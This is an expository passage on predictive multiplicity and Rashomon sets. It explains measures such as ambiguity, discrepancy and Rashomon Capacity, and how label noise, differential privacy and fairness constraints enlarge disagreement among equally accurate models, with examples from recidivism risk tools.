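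The solver tracks the best classifier found so far and a proven limit on how good any classifier could be. When the two meet, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, they still give lower and upper bounds on discrepancy.

Computing ambiguity requires a separate program for each case. Each program forces the classifier to contradict the baseline on that case and minimizes the error rate over the whole dataset. If the lowest error rate is within ε of the baseline's, the case counts towards ambiguity. The solver runs only once per case, because the same error rates give the ambiguity for every value of ε.

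Minimizing a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as logistic loss, would be much faster, but it could overstate or understate how much equally good models disagree. This is because a classifier can be close to the best on one measure but not the other.

### Conflicting predictions about reoffending

Marx and colleagues applied these programs to eight datasets about defendants and released prisoners in the United States, each with 5,380 to 114,522 records. The outcomes included rearrest and failure to appear in court. The researchers duplicated records with the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Their best linear classifiers were wrong on 31% to 38% of training cases. With ε = 1%, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

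For one of them, compas_arrest, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The upper limit on discrepancy was about 66%, so the models shared most of their errors. Still, a developer could have changed the predictions for one person in six by switching to a classifier with almost the same accuracy, whose error rate on test data was 34.5%, compared with 33.4% for the baseline. Being 25 or younger added 7.7 points to a person's score in one of these two models and 0.5 in the other.

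Most of this disagreement would not have shown up in a more conventional analysis. Marx and colleagues also ran one, training 1,100 logistic regression models on the same data and varying only the penalties on the weights. Among the good models in this pool, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy was 7%.

A single figure for a whole dataset can also hide large differences between groups. On compas_violent, a dataset on rearrest for violent crimes, the developer's choice among equally good models could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians.

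Such gaps are partly structural. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) reports that, in experiments on artificial data, models conflicted more on members of minority groups and on unusual cases close to the decision boundary. Errors can also be concentrated in a small group because the tolerance ε is a share of the whole dataset. If a group makes up 2% of the records and ε = 1%, a model could make extra errors on half the group and remain in the Rashomon set, provided it did as well as the baseline on everyone else.

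### Rashomon Capacity

Many systems produce a probability, and a later step turns it into a decision. Ambiguity and discrepancy measure only disagreement between decisions, so they can exaggerate how much the models differ. If one model gives a patient a 49% chance of infection and another gives 51%, a 50% threshold turns almost identical probabilities into opposite decisions.

Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon Capacity measures how much the models' scores themselves vary for a single case. With c classes, it ranges from 1 to c. It is 1 only if every model gives the case the same scores, and c only if, for each class, some model gives that class a probability of 1. Adding models to the set never lowers it.

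The definition compares probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. Write f(x) for the list of class probabilities that model f gives to case x. Then

C(x) = max over P of min over q of Σ P(f) D(f(x)‖q)

Rashomon Capacity = 2^C(x)

P assigns a weight to each model in the Rashomon set, and the weights add up to 1. For any given weights, the best q is the weighted average of the models' scores, so the sum measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The outer maximum picks the weights that make this spread as large as possible. (In an infinite set, where no weighting may reach the maximum exactly, the definition uses the limit.)

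C(x) is also the capacity, in bits, of a communication channel. In this channel, a sender picks a model, and a receiver sees only a class drawn at random from that model's probabilities for x. If all the models give the same probabilities, the receiver learns nothing about which one the sender picked, and C(x) = 0. If two models are certain of opposite classes, the receiver can always tell them apart, and C(x) = 1 bit.

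Suppose there are two classes, and two models give the first class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. By symmetry, the models get equal weight and q is (0.5, 0.5). Each model's divergence from q is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.278, so the capacity is 2^0.278 ≈ 1.21. The same formula gives these values for other sets of scores:

| Probabilities given to the first class | C(x) in bits | Rashomon Capacity |
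|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.0003 | 1.0002 |
| 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.016 | 1.01 |
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.278 | 1.21 |
| 0.10 and 0.85 | 0.459 | 1.37 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |

Hsu and Calmon use the sets in the second and fourth rows to show that three models can conflict less than two. They also warn that the capacity can look small when the conflict is serious. Scores of 0.10 and 0.85 would lead to opposite decisions in most settings, but their capacity is 1.37, which is closer to the minimum than to the maximum. They recommend reporting the capacity for both scores and decisions. At a threshold of 50%, the capacity for decisions would be 2 in every row of the table, if a score of exactly 0.50 counts for either class.

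At most c models are needed to determine the capacity for a given case, however large the Rashomon set is. In the second row of the table, for example, the model with the score of 0.50 gets no weight, so removing it doesn't change the capacity. An analyst with a two-class problem therefore needs only the highest and lowest scores that good models can give, although different models may give those scores for different people.

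A tiny Rashomon ratio is not evidence that the good models agree. In Hsu and Calmon's experiments with neural networks, the estimated ratio was almost zero because the networks had so many possible settings, yet a substantial share of cases had a capacity above 1 even at a tolerance of 0.01.

### The range of scores a person could receive

Watson-Daniels and colleagues report the highest and lowest scores directly. Their viable prediction range for a case x is

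V(x) = [min over f ∈ R(ε) of f(x), max over f ∈ R(ε) of f(x)]

where f(x) is now the probability of the outcome of interest, such as a loan default. In one of their examples, two models make the same yes-or-no prediction for each of 400 points, so ambiguity and discrepancy between them are zero. Their average losses are 0.41 and 0.42. But one gives a certain point a risk of 9.3% and the other gives it 40.0%. Thresholds can therefore hide a conflict as well as exaggerate one, which matters wherever the score itself affects the outcome, as when a lender sets interest rates by risk.

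They also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to scores. A model now contradicts the baseline on a case if their scores differ by at least a threshold the user chooses for the application. A five-point difference in predicted risk might matter to a doctor choosing a treatment but not in other applications.

To find the ranges for logistic regression, they retrain the model many times for each person. Each time, they require that person's score to be at least, or at most, a given value, and check whether the best model that meets this requirement is still within the tolerance. This gives the exact ambiguity if the tolerance applies to the training loss and the values tried include the ones exactly at the threshold. If the tolerance applies to another performance measure, such as how well the model ranks people by risk, the method gives only a lower bound on the ambiguity.

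For two classes, the ends of the range determine the Rashomon Capacity. The range is easier to explain to the person concerned because it is in the same units as the score, but the capacity also applies to problems with more than two classes. The range can mislead slightly, because there may be scores between its ends that no good model can produce.

### Average disagreement between pairs of models

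None of these measures records how many models disagree. Suppose 99 of 100 good models flag a patient and one does not. Ambiguity counts that patient the same way it would if the models were split 50 to 50.

Average pairwise disagreement distinguishes a single dissenting model from an even split. It is the chance that two different models, drawn at random from a collection, make different predictions about the same case. If r of K models flag a patient, r(K − r) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs disagree. Among 100 models, 99 of the 4,950 pairs (2%) disagree when one model dissents, compared with 2,500 pairs (50.5%) when the models split evenly.

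Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used this measure to study RisCanvi, a system that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. They built a dataset of about 17,500 releases from prison and used it to find 78 alternative scoring systems, each with an error rate within one percentage point of the best one found. On average, two of these systems made the same prediction for 91% of people in the test data. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of people.

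The other 30% or so got a conflicting prediction from at least one scoring system. Within this pool, ambiguity is therefore about 30%, while average pairwise disagreement is 9%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would think the predictions much more arbitrary than a reader who saw only the second.

Singh and Castillo also proved a lower limit on average agreement. For K models with an average error rate e, the limit is about 1 − 2e(1 − e)K/(K − 1), which is reached when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible over the cases. The four classifiers in the 100-point example reach this limit. Exactly one of them misclassifies any given point, so three of the six pairs disagree about that point, and average agreement is 50%. For 78 models that each have a 35% error rate, roughly that of individual scoring systems in the study, the limit would be about 54%.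 The observed agreement of 91% is far higher because the scoring systems mostly made the same mistakes. They disagreed mainly about people close to the decision threshold, even though they gave very different weights to the same facts.

### How many models a measurement needs

Most developers cannot list a whole Rashomon set, so the quality of their measurements depends on how they sample it. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small sample can measure disagreement. They define a person's conflict ratio as the share of models whose prediction for that person is in the minority. The ratio runs from 0 if the models are unanimous to 0.5 if they are evenly split. A dataset's δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds δ, so setting δ to zero gives ordinary ambiguity.

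Frohnapfel and colleagues measure individuals partly for a legal reason. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' accuracy for "specific persons", and they argue that conflict ratios are one way to do so. This is an interpretation, since the Act does not explain how to choose or assess those persons. Its full wording is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider might argue that figures for groups are enough.

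They first built an artificial dataset in which half the points had labels that no model could predict better than a coin toss, so the correct conflict ratio for those points was 0.5. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 records, varying only the settings and the seed, the trees agreed too often, so the estimates were far too low. With only 200 trees, each trained on 800 records drawn at random from the 8,000, the estimates were close to the correct ratios.

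They then compared small samples with complete lists from TreeFARMS, the algorithm that finds every good sparse tree. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 trees from varied training runs gave an ambiguity of 0.48, while the full set of more than two million trees gave 0.52. The tolerance of 0.05 applied to accuracy after a penalty for each leaf.

This seems to contradict Marx and colleagues, who found less than a quarter of the true ambiguity with a pool of 1,100 models. The two studies used different model classes and tolerances, so the figures are not directly comparable. Marx and colleagues also changed only the penalties, while Frohnapfel and colleagues changed the training data as well, which their other experiments showed to be important. A few hundred models can be enough if their training runs differ in the right ways; otherwise, even many more may not help.

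The small samples were less reliable for estimating how evenly the models split. When δ was above zero, the samples overestimated δ-ambiguity on two datasets and underestimated it on a third. Frohnapfel and colleagues attribute this partly to weighting, because every tree counts equally in a complete list, while ordinary training produces some trees much more often than others.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

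One use for these measurements is deciding which predictions a person should check. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) propose a score for this purpose in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. The score is the distance between the models' average probability and 0.50, minus the average amount each model's probability changes when the input changes very slightly. If the models' average probability is 0.90 and small changes to the input move their probabilities by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Cases that score below a chosen threshold go to a human reviewer.

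One experiment used 100 versions of BERT, a language model, trained to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. All had error rates within three percentage points of the best version's. When the system relied on a single version, about 40% of its wrong predictions went unreviewed, compared with about 25% with three versions and about 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came from the first ten versions. However, using more versions also meant that reviewers had to check more predictions that were already correct.

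The score also tracked pairwise disagreement, discrepancy and prediction range among the 100 versions more closely than earlier scores did. Using five versions instead of one improved the match considerably, so one model's confidence is a poor guide to whether other good models would agree with it.

Banerjee and colleagues stress that models can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. In the hospital example, every rule is wrong about the same 50 patients, and the rules disagree about only ten others. A reviewer who checked only the disputed cases would find at most six of the baseline's errors and miss the other 50.

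### Whether to count models that nobody would train

Ambiguity and discrepancy are often criticized for giving full weight to hypothetical models. The classifier behind the 17% discrepancy on compas_arrest came from a solver whose only objective was to maximize disagreement with the baseline, and no developer would train a model that way. For judging how much a real system's predictions depend on chance, the 91% agreement among Singh and Castillo's scoring systems seems more relevant than the worst case.

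Marx and colleagues answer that a pool of models that were convenient to train can reveal conflict but cannot rule it out, as the difference between 10% and 44% shows. Frohnapfel and colleagues, who favour small samples, also accept that a conflict ratio of zero may mean only that the sample lacked variety. Singh and Castillo describe their agreement figure as a property of their procedure. To show that no good model would reverse a particular person's prediction, they would need a separate calculation for that person. The integer program for ambiguity does this calculation for linear classifiers.

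It is also hard to say which models nobody would train. An integer program produced Singh and Castillo's 78 scoring systems by searching for accurate systems whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups, so these did not come from ordinary training either. Once developers search the Rashomon set for models with desirable properties, the models that standard training tends to produce are no longer a good guide to the ones they might deploy. A person who contests a decision may need to show only that an equally accurate model would have decided otherwise, whether or not anyone was likely to train it.

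This reply is strongest for simple model classes such as short scoring systems, where every member is a model someone could reasonably use. It is much weaker for very flexible classes, where ambiguity can reach 100% and the worst case no longer distinguishes a doubtful prediction from a secure one. For large neural networks, average disagreement over varied training runs is more informative, though it can't prove that no equally good model would reverse a given prediction.

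## How noise, privacy and fairness constraints enlarge the set

Good models often make up a large share of the hypothesis class when the data are about people, such as records of reoffending, illness or loan repayment. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to label noise. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and clerks sometimes record an outcome wrongly.

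According to one argument, noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case, which widens the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. Analysts notice the gap and switch to a simpler class of models, which has a larger Rashomon ratio.

Privacy protection and fairness rules can also make equally good models disagree more, but they do so by different routes.

### What flipped labels do to the loss

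Suppose each yes-or-no label flips with probability ρ, where ρ is below 1/2, and let L be a model's true risk under 0-1 loss before any flips. Afterwards, the model is wrong if it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, or if it was right before and the label flipped. Its risk becomes

L(1 − ρ) + (1 − L)ρ = L(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

With ρ = 0.2, a risk of 0.10 becomes 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.26. The loss on each case is either 0 or 1, so its variance is the risk times one minus the risk. The variance rises from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924.

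Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance always rises with ρ in this range. They assume that some model in the class has a true risk below 1/2 − γ, where γ is the tolerance of the population's Rashomon set. This means every model in that set does better than chance. Label flips then raise each model's risk towards 1/2, where the variance is greatest. They prove similar results for flips that are more likely for some cases than others, and for two Gaussian clusters of cases that move closer together.

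By the same formula, noise multiplies the gap between two models' risks by 1 − 2ρ, because the added ρ cancels when we subtract one noisy risk from the other. With ρ = 0.2, a model that was 1.5 percentage points worse than the best becomes 0.9 points worse, so it enters the population's Rashomon set at a tolerance of 0.01. The order of the models does not change, so at a fixed tolerance the set keeps all its members and may gain new ones.

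In the hospital example, a tolerance of 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) excluded the forehead-only rule if the ear-only rule was the best in the class. If 30% of the diagnoses were flipped at random, the expected gap between the two rules would fall from 0.2 percentage points to 0.08, and the forehead-only rule would normally qualify. In a sample of 1,000 patients, the gap shrinks this much only on average, because a particular set of flips may happen to favour one rule.

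The effect is stronger when the tolerance is a percentage of the best model's loss. A 5% tolerance on a risk of 0.10 admits models up to 0.5 percentage points worse than the best. On a risk of 0.26, it admits models up to 1.3 percentage points worse, and the gaps between models have also shrunk.

### From variance to simpler models

The second step rests on a bound on how far training performance can mislead. For a finite class and 0-1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the population's Rashomon set satisfies

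true risk − empirical risk ≤ (2/3n) ln(N/δ) + √((2σ²/n) ln(N/δ))

where n is the number of training cases, N is the number of models in that set, and σ² is the largest loss variance among them. Suppose the set contains a million models, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. If noise raises σ² from 0.09 to 0.1924, the bound rises from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points.

This shows that the worst-case gap may grow, but not that the actual gap does. Beyond roughly this point, further noise cannot raise the tighter of the two available limits, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that ignores the variance, gives a limit of 9.2 points for the same million models at any noise level. An analyst also cannot calculate the new bound, since it depends on the unknown population, and Semenova and colleagues offer it as motivation, not as a working tool. The new bound also shrinks as n grows, so this step matters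 little for very large datasets, whereas the shrinking of gaps between models does not depend on n.

Their experiments give more direct support. The researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels in four real datasets and fitted decision trees with CART, a standard algorithm. At a fixed depth, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened as the noise increased. They also set the depth by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and keeps the setting that does best on the held-back part. This produced shallower trees for noisier data. With gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, it produced models with fewer trees.

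The third step concerns what analysts do, but these experiments only simulate the choices of an analyst who relies on cross-validation. Real analysts may be committed to a particular kind of model or may control overfitting in other ways, such as averaging many complex models. Semenova and colleagues themselves complain that practitioners often use complicated models on noisy data. The step is therefore better as advice to analysts than as an explanation of why the ratios in existing datasets are large.

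### Why simpler classes have larger ratios

The fourth step is easiest to see with full decision trees, in which every path has d yes-or-no splits. Such a tree has 2^d leaves, each labelled yes or no, so there are 2^(2^d) possible labellings. That is 16 at depth two and 256 at depth three.

Semenova and colleagues assume that in every good tree, each leaf classifies at least εn more training cases correctly than incorrectly. Changing the label of any leaf then adds enough errors to push the tree out of the Rashomon set. For each arrangement of questions, at most one labelling can be good, so the ratio is at most 1/16 at depth two and 1/256 at depth three. They also assume that there are fewer than 2^(2^d) features, and that at least d of these are so poor that no tree built from them alone is good. They conclude that under these conditions the ratio is always smaller at depth d + 1 than at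 depth d.

The first assumption is strict. At ε = 0.05, each leaf must have a surplus of correct cases equal to 5% of the dataset, so a tree can have no more than 20 leaves, and the result covers trees up to depth four at most. The proof also counts a tree as good if it uses at least one of the better features anywhere and labels its leaves correctly. The stated assumptions don't guarantee that such a tree is good, since one good split at the bottom may not make up for poor splits elsewhere.

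The measurements are therefore more convincing than the theorem. Across 19 datasets, Semenova and colleagues measured the Rashomon ratio for decision trees with maximum depths from one to seven, and the pattern Rashomon ratio for linear models with one to four non-zero coefficients. Both ratios fell as the models became more complex, as the Rashomon ratio did in the earlier Rashomon curves. They counted the good trees with TreeFARMS and all the trees in the class with a formula. With ten features, the formula gives 42 trees of depth at most one, 14,442 of depth at most two, and about 1.08 billion of depth at most three.

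These counts also show why a larger ratio can accompany a smaller set. Suppose noise leads an analyst to reduce the maximum depth from three to two, and the ratio rises a hundredfold. The class shrinks by a factor of about 75,000, so the number of good trees still falls by a factor of about 750. The higher ratio also doesn't show that the remaining good trees disagree more.

### A ratio that rises while the set shrinks

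Ridge regression gives an exact example of the same effect, with noise in the predictors instead of the labels. Semenova and colleagues add independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance λ to every predictor value. Averaged over this noise, the squared error increases by λ times the sum of the squared weights, which is equivalent to raising the ridge penalty strength from C to C + λ.

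They restrict the class to weights whose penalty alone does not exceed a maximum loss, which makes it a ball that shrinks as the penalty grows. The Rashomon set is an ellipsoid, as before. Dividing its volume by the ball's gives

Rashomon ratio = (ε/M)^(p/2) × ∏ᵢ √((C + λ)/(sᵢ + C + λ))

where M is the maximum loss, p is the number of predictors, and the sᵢ measure how much the cases vary in each of p perpendicular directions. Each factor in the product grows with λ if its sᵢ is above zero, so the ratio rises with noise.

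In the earlier example of two standardized temperature readings with a correlation of 0.99, the two values of sᵢ are 1.99 and 0.01 when squared error is averaged over patients. If C = 0.01 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, the area of the Rashomon set falls by 60% and the area of the class falls by 91%, so the ratio of the first to the second more than quadruples. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the set's volume and the ratio move in opposite directions. The noise makes good models a larger share of the class while restricting their weights to a smaller region.

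### Pattern diversity

To measure whether noise makes good models disagree, Semenova and colleagues introduce pattern diversity. It is the average share of training cases on which two patterns of predictions differ, when both patterns come at random from those the Rashomon set can produce. If aᵢ is the share of these patterns that classify case i correctly, then

pattern diversity = (2/n) Σᵢ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

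A case contributes nothing if all the patterns agree on it, and contributes most if they split evenly.

In the 100-point dataset with four tied linear classifiers, each point is misclassified by exactly one of the four. Every aᵢ is therefore 0.75, and the diversity is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. This is lower than the 50% average disagreement between two different classifiers because the definition also includes pairs in which a pattern is compared with itself.

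Unlike average pairwise disagreement, pattern diversity does not depend on how many models produce each pattern. Adding more and more copies of one model would drive average pairwise disagreement toward zero but leave pattern diversity unchanged. But because a pattern produced by one model counts as much as a pattern produced by a million, pattern diversity is a poor guide to how two typical models compare.

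Pattern diversity has an upper limit that depends on the lowest empirical risk, L(f₀):

pattern diversity ≤ 2(L(f₀) + ε)(1 − L(f₀) − ε) + 2ε

The four tied classifiers reach this limit exactly. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 22% when the best model's error rate is 10%, and about 41% when that rate is 26%. Semenova and colleagues prove that label noise raises the limit, provided the best model's expected noisy error stays below 1/2 − ε. They have no matching lower limit, so their result allows for more disagreement under noise but does not guarantee it.

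Semenova and colleagues tested how label noise affects the Rashomon set by flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, with 25 random draws at each noise level. They used TreeFARMS to find every good sparse tree of depth four. On average, more noise produced more good trees and more distinct prediction patterns. Pattern diversity also tended to rise, except on FICO and Bar, two datasets they suspect were already very noisy, where it stayed about the same. Linear classifiers showed similar increases.

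This experiment is better evidence than the four-step argument that noise enlarges the Rashomon set, because it kept the model class fixed and did not depend on how analysts behave. However, the result applies to 0-1 loss. Under a loss that penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, such as exponential loss, one mislabelled outlier could dominate the total loss and leave only a small set of good models.

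### Randomness added for privacy

Developers who train on sensitive records sometimes add noise deliberately. Differential privacy is a guarantee that the distribution of possible trained models barely depends on any one person's record. Formally, if two datasets D and D′ differ in a single record, a training procedure T must satisfy, for every set of models A,

Pr[T(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^b × Pr[T(D′) ∈ A] + δ

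The privacy parameter b is usually written ε, but here ε is the tolerance. A smaller b means more privacy. If δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.65 when b = 0.5, and by at most about 12 when b = 2.5.

*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models disagree when only this added noise changes between training runs. If a share p of the runs gives a person a positive prediction, that person's disagreement score is 4p(1 − p). This is twice the chance that two independent runs conflict, so it is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they split evenly.

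For the simplest private method, which trains a logistic regression normally and then adds normally distributed noise to its weights, they derive an exact formula:

p = Φ(wᵀx / (‖x‖ τ))

Here w is the vector of original weights, x is the case, ‖x‖ is its length, τ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A case with length 1 and wᵀx = 1 has a predicted probability of 73% under the original weights. With τ = 0.5, nearly 98% of runs give a positive prediction and the disagreement is 0.09. With τ = 2, only 69% do and the disagreement is 0.85. Among cases of equal length, disagreement is highest for those closest to the decision boundary.

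For other methods, they relied on retraining. At each privacy level, they trained 5,000 private logistic regressions on an artificial dataset and on four real ones about credit and health, and 50 neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Disagreement rose on every dataset as privacy increased. For one 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour, the disagreement score was about 55% at b = 2.5, and most models classified her tumour correctly. At b = 0.5, 58% of the models classified it as malignant and 42% as benign, which raised the score to 97%.

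A low average can hide high disagreement on some examples. On CIFAR-10, at the strongest privacy level in the study, disagreement averaged 0.11 but was at least 0.81 for 5% of the images. On a dataset about couples' contraceptive choices, predictions depended more on the noise for people aged 16 to 30 than for those aged 30 to 40, although the difference narrowed at the highest privacy levels.

This kind of noise widens the range of models that training may return, and some of these may be too inaccurate to belong to the Rashomon set. Strictly speaking, the noise does not enlarge the set itself, because it leaves the data, the loss and the model class unchanged, and ordinary logistic regression often has a single best solution. Kulynych and colleagues did not filter out the inaccurate models, because discarding a private model after checking its accuracy on the data would weaken the privacy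 guarantee.

On the contraception data, average disagreement rose from 0.51 at b = 1.75 to 0.90 at the stronger level, b = 0.5. But the models' average score for ranking couples correctly fell from 67 to 58, where guessing scores 50. At the stronger level, the score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly seven points. Many of the conflicts at that level were therefore between poor models and somewhat better ones.

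An experiment on the artificial data separated the two causes. Among models within one percentage point of the best non-private model's accuracy, disagreement on some cases still reached about 0.8. Disagreement also varied with the privacy level among models of similar accuracy. More accurate private training would therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

### Fairness constraints

A fairness rule can increase disagreement between the best models, even though it excludes some models. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Each case has a single number, and a classifier predicts positive above some threshold. Without a fairness rule, a threshold of 0 alone has the lowest error. The fairness rule requires the two groups' true-positive and false-positive rates to differ by no more than 0.1 on average, and the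 threshold of 0 fails because its difference is 0.15. Two thresholds, one on either side of 0, tie for the lowest error among those that pass, and they classify the cases between them differently.

Both thresholds were available before the rule, but their error was too high to tie with the best model. The rule excluded that model, which raised the lowest achievable error to their level. If the tolerance were still measured from the excluded model's error, adding the rule could only shrink the set. Whether a fairness constraint enlarges a Rashomon set therefore depends on whether the baseline is the best model overall or the best one that meets the constraint. A developer bound by the rule has to use the second baseline.

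Models that are all fair and accurate can still disagree because, like the four tied classifiers, they can make their mistakes on entirely different cases. If each model spreads its mistakes evenly across the groups, they all have the same accuracy in every group, even when ambiguity is 100%. Long and colleagues prove that such models exist for any dataset if the model class is unrestricted, apart from rounding in very small groups.

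They also tested several methods for making classifiers fairer. They trained ten versions each of a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a logistic regression, changing only the seed, and applied the methods to each version. On data from a Brazilian college entrance exam, the average difference between groups fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But under two of the methods, the scores of about half the students varied much more from seed to seed than before, while those of the other half varied less. In a separate test on American high-school students, a fairness method left roughly half the predictions stable but made about 20% of them little better than coin flips.

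Making models fairer doesn't have to cause this increase. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of the students in the Brazilian data. For one of the other two, strict and lenient versions of the fairness requirement gave about the same spread of scores, which suggests that the instability came more from the method itself than from how much fairness it achieved. The corrected scores also tended to cluster near 0 and 1. A student whose scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 before the correction might have scores ranging from 0 to 1 after it, so the spread could grow a lot even if the yes-or-no decisions conflicted as often as before.

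*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports a similar effect with a different fairness method. In this study, adjusting decision thresholds to equalize accuracy between groups made predictions more arbitrary for every group.

### Balancing the data and varying the training run

When one outcome is rare, analysts often rebalance the dataset by duplicating rare cases, deleting some common ones, or creating artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, write that the known side effects include greater predictive multiplicity, less reliable probabilities, and changes in which variables seem important. They also argue that the rarity of an outcome is a weak indicator of how hard a dataset is to classify, and so is a poor basis for choosing a balancing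 method.

Balancing a dataset can raise the limit on discrepancy from the previous section. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have an infection. A rule that flags nobody has an error rate of 5%, so the best model in a model class containing that rule has an error rate of at most 5%. At ε = 0.01, the limit is then at most 2 × 5% + 1% = 11%. If the analyst copies the infected patients' records until there are 950 of them, matching the 950 uninfected patients, flagging nobody is wrong half the time. If the best model's error rate on the balanced data is 30%, the limit is 2 × 30% + 1% = 61%.

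Balancing loosens the limit on false alarms but tightens the limit on missed infections. In the original data, the tolerance allows ten extra errors of any kind. In the balanced data, it allows 19 extra false alarms or one extra missed infection, because each infected patient now counts 19 times. The good models may therefore disagree more about healthy patients and less about infected ones.

The effect of the random choices in ordinary training also depends on the data. Apicella and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on two image datasets, varying the initial weights, data order and dropout separately. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy was about 86%, but was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images where average accuracy was about 93%. The harder task produced more conflict, as expected from the limits on disagreement, but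 two datasets are too few to establish a rule.

The 50% conflict on CIFAR-10 must combine the conflicts of several networks. The best network has an error rate of about 13%, so with a tolerance of 3%, any other network can contradict it on at most about 29% of the images. Ambiguity also levelled off at moderate tolerances, so relatively few networks were enough to reveal most of the disputed images.

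On the tabular datasets, varying all three random choices together gave about the same results as varying only the initial weights. A study that fixes the initial weights and changes only the data order would therefore miss much of the disagreement between ordinary training runs.

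## Multiplicity that more data cannot remove

Parikh divides the causes of multiplicity into three groups. Statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes, including the label noise of the last section. Structural causes are part of the learning problem, such as a loss with several equally low minima or an important variable that nobody recorded. Procedural causes come from how people and algorithms search for a model, such as where a training run starts, when it stops, and which models the analyst allows. In Parikh's account, statistical multiplicity vanishes as the sample grows, structural multiplicity persists, and better algorithms or a broader model class could in principle remove procedural multiplicity.

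### What a larger sample removes

Statistical multiplicity vanishes with more data only if the tolerance ε shrinks too. The gap between a model's training error and its true error is at most of the order of √(d/n), where n is the number of cases and d measures the flexibility of the class. Quadrupling the data therefore halves this limit. If the analyst lowers ε at the same rate, the Rashomon set shrinks toward the best models. If ε stays at 1%, the set converges to the population's Rashomon set for that tolerance, which may be large. Suppose the ear-only rule is truly 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the forehead-only rule. A million records would be enough to detect this difference, but the forehead-only rule would stay in the set because the difference is smaller than the tolerance.

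Ganesh and colleagues instead separate the irreducible complexity of the process that generates the data from the difficulty of approximating that process with a finite sample, which better data and algorithms can reduce. They therefore treat noise as permanent, while Parikh lists it among the causes that vanish with more data. The two views are compatible because no number of records makes a random diagnosis predictable, but enough records will show which rule predicts best on average.

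Some procedural causes of multiplicity also remain with unlimited data. Parikh includes restrictive model classes among them. For example, the four linear classifiers that tied on 100 points would still tie if the analyst copied those points a million times, because no straight line fits the pattern. A class that allowed the two features to interact would contain a perfect classifier, and the tie would disappear.

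### Partial identification

Econometricians have a separate theory of the uncertainty that remains with unlimited data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even when the exact distribution of the observations is known. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one. Reward functions can also be partially identified, when several fit the same behaviour.

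Suppose a log shows that a pump and a lamp are both on half the time and both off the other half. In one model, the pump switches on and off at random and the lamp copies it. In another, the lamp switches at random and the pump copies the lamp. Both models fit the log perfectly, however long it is, but they make different predictions about what happens if someone switches the pump off by hand. The first model predicts that the lamp always turns off too, while the second predicts that the lamp is unaffected and is off only half the time.

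This is the smallest case of a construction in *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026), where variables copy one another along the branches of a tree. Ten variables can form a billion such trees. All of them produce the same observations, but any two imply different results for at least one intervention.

Manski's method gives the range of possible answers without assuming either model. During half of the log, the pump and the lamp were both off. During the other half the pump was on, so we cannot tell from the log whether the lamp would have been off if the pump had been off. If someone forces the pump off, the probability that the lamp is off is at least 0.5 and at most 1. One model gives 0.5 and the other gives 1. The width of this range, 0.5, is the share of the time the pump was on, and a longer log does not reduce it.

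No analysis of the log can reliably tell the two models apart. Suppose a method concludes with probability p that the lamp copies the pump. The log has the same distribution under both models, so p is the same whichever is true. The method errs with probability p if the pump copies the lamp, and with probability at least 1 − p if the lamp copies the pump. At least one of these error probabilities is 1/2 or more. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, proves this for any two mechanisms that generate the same data but give different answers to a question.

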